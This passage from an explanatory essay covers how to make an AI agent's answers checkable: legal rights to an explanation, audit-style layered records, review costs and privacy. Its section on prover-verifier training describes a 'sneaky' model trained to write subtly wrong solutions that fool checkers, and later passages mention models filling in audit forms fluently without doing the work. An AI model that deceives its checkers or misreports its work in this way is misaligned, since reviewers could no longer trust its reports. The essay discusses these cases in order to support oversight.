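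The CJEU decided that she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't readily understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful as well as clear. According to the Austrian court, the information Dun & Bradstreet had given the woman suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An explanation of any other assessment, however clear, wouldn't help her challenge the refusal.

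But the Court did not require the company to give her everything she needed to verify the explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended that the company disclose the formula, the values assigned to her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Under the judgment, a company that objects because of trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An outsider may therefore have to do the checking for her.

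| Rule | Is a log required? | Is an understandable account required? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS 1215 | Yes, a record of work and evidence | Yes, for an experienced auditor | Audits and reviews under the Board's standards |
| FDA guidance | No | Yes, for a health professional | Advisory software that seeks exemption from the device rules |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Yes | No | High-risk AI systems |
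| AI Act, Article 13 | No, but instructions may have to cover the logs | Yes, for the deployer | High-risk AI systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | Yes, for the person affected | Serious decisions based on most Annex III systems |
| GDPR, as the Court reads it | No | Yes, for the person affected | Serious decisions based solely on automated processing |

In practice, both rights to an explanation still depend on records. An organisation that kept no record of how it reached a decision could describe its usual procedure, but would have trouble showing that it followed it for that decision.

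None of the European rules would normally cover a chatbot that answers a question about a company's revenue.

### Why a complete log can be unreadable

Suppose an agent writes a report after opening 150 web pages of 3,000 words each. Its log contains 450,000 words of source text, not counting reasoning or tool calls. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need 30 hours to read that text once.

Searching the log is quicker, but software records events in the order they happened, whereas a reviewer starts with a sentence in the answer and wants to know what it is based on. The two revenue figures might be thousands of lines apart, with the division later still. If the agent opened three versions of document A, a search for "480" will find all three without showing which one the calculation used. Missing steps are also hard to notice, because a reviewer has to know that A should have been read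 a second time before she can see that the log contains no second reading.

A fuller log doesn't necessarily help a reviewer. An operator could save every number a model computed on the way to an answer, but few people could use the record. The Court's objection to describing every step applies here too.

Auditors keep records at more than one level. Under AS 1215, they write a short document that identifies all the significant findings, with references to the detailed records where needed. A reviewer can start with the summary and look up only the parts she doubts. The FDA similarly recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available.

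The short document can also leave out things that belong in the log. According to the Board's appendix, auditors don't need to keep information that at first seemed to contradict their conclusion but turned out to be wrong. If an agent divided by the wrong year's revenue and then corrected the mistake, the log should still include the mistake, but the summary can omit it.

A summary written by a model has the same weakness as any work report. References help because a reviewer can look up "calculator call 37" and check whether it is missing or about something else.

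### Training a model to write checkable answers

A different approach is to train the model to write answers that are themselves easier for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer made its written solutions harder for people to evaluate.

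Their method uses two models of different sizes. The larger one, the prover, writes a solution, and the smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely the solution is to be correct. The prover has two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns one for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier. Training goes in rounds:

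1. The researchers train the verifier to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, using solutions from provers in previous rounds.
2. They train the prover against this verifier, assigning it one of the two roles at random each time.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and start again.

The reward has to meet two conditions. A solution that fits the role must always earn more than one that doesn't, and among those that fit, a more convincing solution must earn more. If *v* is the verifier's score between 0 and 1, one simple rule that works is

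reward = 1 + v if the solution fits the role, and 0 otherwise

A helpful prover therefore gains nothing from a convincing wrong answer, unlike a model trained on people's approval.

Kirchner and colleagues found that the verifier became harder to fool as training went on. To their surprise, people with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only a small model had checked solutions during training.

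But people became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors grew subtler. The researchers' idea of legibility has two parts, that people accept correct solutions and that similar-looking wrong ones don't fool them. Only the first part improved for human readers. The second test became harder because each round produced a more deceptive prover, so the result doesn't mean that people's judgement got worse.

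The helpful prover solved more problems than the model it was trained from, but fewer than a model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

The training required problems with known answers so that the software could check the solutions. School mathematics is easy to check this way, but a claim about why a company grew is much harder. The researchers also point out that a solution can be legible, meaning easy to check, even if it doesn't show how the model actually reached its answer.

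### A record for the revenue example

A reviewer needs only a short record for the answer "Revenue grew 12.5% in 2025 [A]. I recomputed this figure". The page number, dates and call number below are invented.

| Field | Entry | How a reviewer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | "Revenue grew 12.5% in 2025", first sentence of the answer of 3 March 2026 | Compare it with the saved answer |
| Source passage and version | Document A, page 41: revenue of 540 million in 2025 and 480 million in 2024; version of 20 February 2026, copy attached | Read the page and compare the copy with one from the company |
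| Inputs and result | 2025 revenue: 540 million; 2024 revenue: 480 million; (540 − 480) / 480 = 0.125 | Match the inputs to the passage and do the division |
| Contrary evidence | None in the five documents retrieved; list attached | Open the documents on the list and search for others |
| Not checked | Whether the company later restated either figure; whether A contains a misprint; whether the model used A to reach its answer | Look for a restatement; the list itself may be incomplete |
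| Who or what recorded it | The logging software copied the claim, passage and calculator call 37; the model wrote the two fields above | Verify the receipt for call 37; trust in the recorder remains |
| How to repeat it | Take revenue for 2025 and 2024 from page 41 and divide the increase by the 2024 figure | Follow the instructions without using a model |

A reviewer with her own copy of A can check the source passage, the calculation and the instructions in a few minutes, without trusting the model. She needs the saved answer to check the exact wording of the claim. The field about the recorder is harder to check, because even with a valid receipt she has to trust the operator's software.

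The details help a reviewer catch mistakes and explain discrepancies. If the agent had misread 480 as 450, the inputs would not match the passage. If it had used revenue from 2023, the reviewer could see the mistake from the year beside the number, but might miss it in a bare "(540 − 432) / 432". If the company had since restated its revenue, the reviewer could tell from the version date why their copy of A contains a different figure.

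The record can't show whether A led the model to the 12.5%. To check that, the reviewer would have to rerun the system with different figures in A, so the operator should also record the model's version, its settings and the full question.

The "Not checked" field is the easiest to fill in badly. A model could write "None" or add the same harmless warnings to every record. Software can help by listing claims that lack a calculation or source and documents that the system found but never opened, but it can't list a risk that nobody considered.

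### What the record costs

If each record takes four minutes to read and a system produces 1,000 claims a week, checking them all would take about 67 hours. A reviewer could check a random sample instead. If 5% of the claims are wrong and the errors are independent, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of containing at least one wrong claim, because 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. A sample of 45 raises that to 90% and takes three hours. The sample helps her decide whether the system is reliable enough, but nearly all the wrong claims remain in the records she didn't read.

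It makes sense to spend more of the reviewer's time on the claims that could do the most damage. AS 1215 similarly ties the amount of documentation to the risk of a serious misstatement and to how much judgement the work required. When auditors objected to the cost of writing everything down, the PCAOB answered that they didn't have to record every conversation or interim conclusion. Software can record everything with very little effort, so most of the work falls to whoever has to read it.

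A log complete enough to reproduce an answer may also include confidential data, such as a customer's emails or a patient's medical history. An operator could give reviewers only the short record and reserve the full log for an inspector with a duty of secrecy, much as the CJEU requires companies to hand protected information to an authority or a court. Replacing private details with their hashes offers little protection when a detail has few possible values. A century has only about 36,500 dates of birth, so anyone with a computer can hash them all and see which one matches.

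Deleting logs early protects privacy but makes later review impossible. Auditors must keep their records for seven years, while the AI Act's general minimum for logs of high-risk systems is six months. Someone who challenges a decision after a year may find that its log no longer exists.

Finally, people may produce records mainly to satisfy a form. Some auditors who commented on AS 1215 feared it would increase the volume of documentation without improving its quality. The Board argues in its appendix that good records lead to better audits, but offers no measurements there. The risk may be greater with language models, which can fill in every field of a form fluently even if no one did the work.

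An operator can test whether its records give such a reviewer enough information by planting errors. It could take 40 correct records, put the wrong year in ten and an outdated source in another ten, and give all 40 to competent reviewers who had no part in the work. If the reviewers approve most of the faulty records, adding more fields probably won't help, and the operator should find out which existing fields they skipped.
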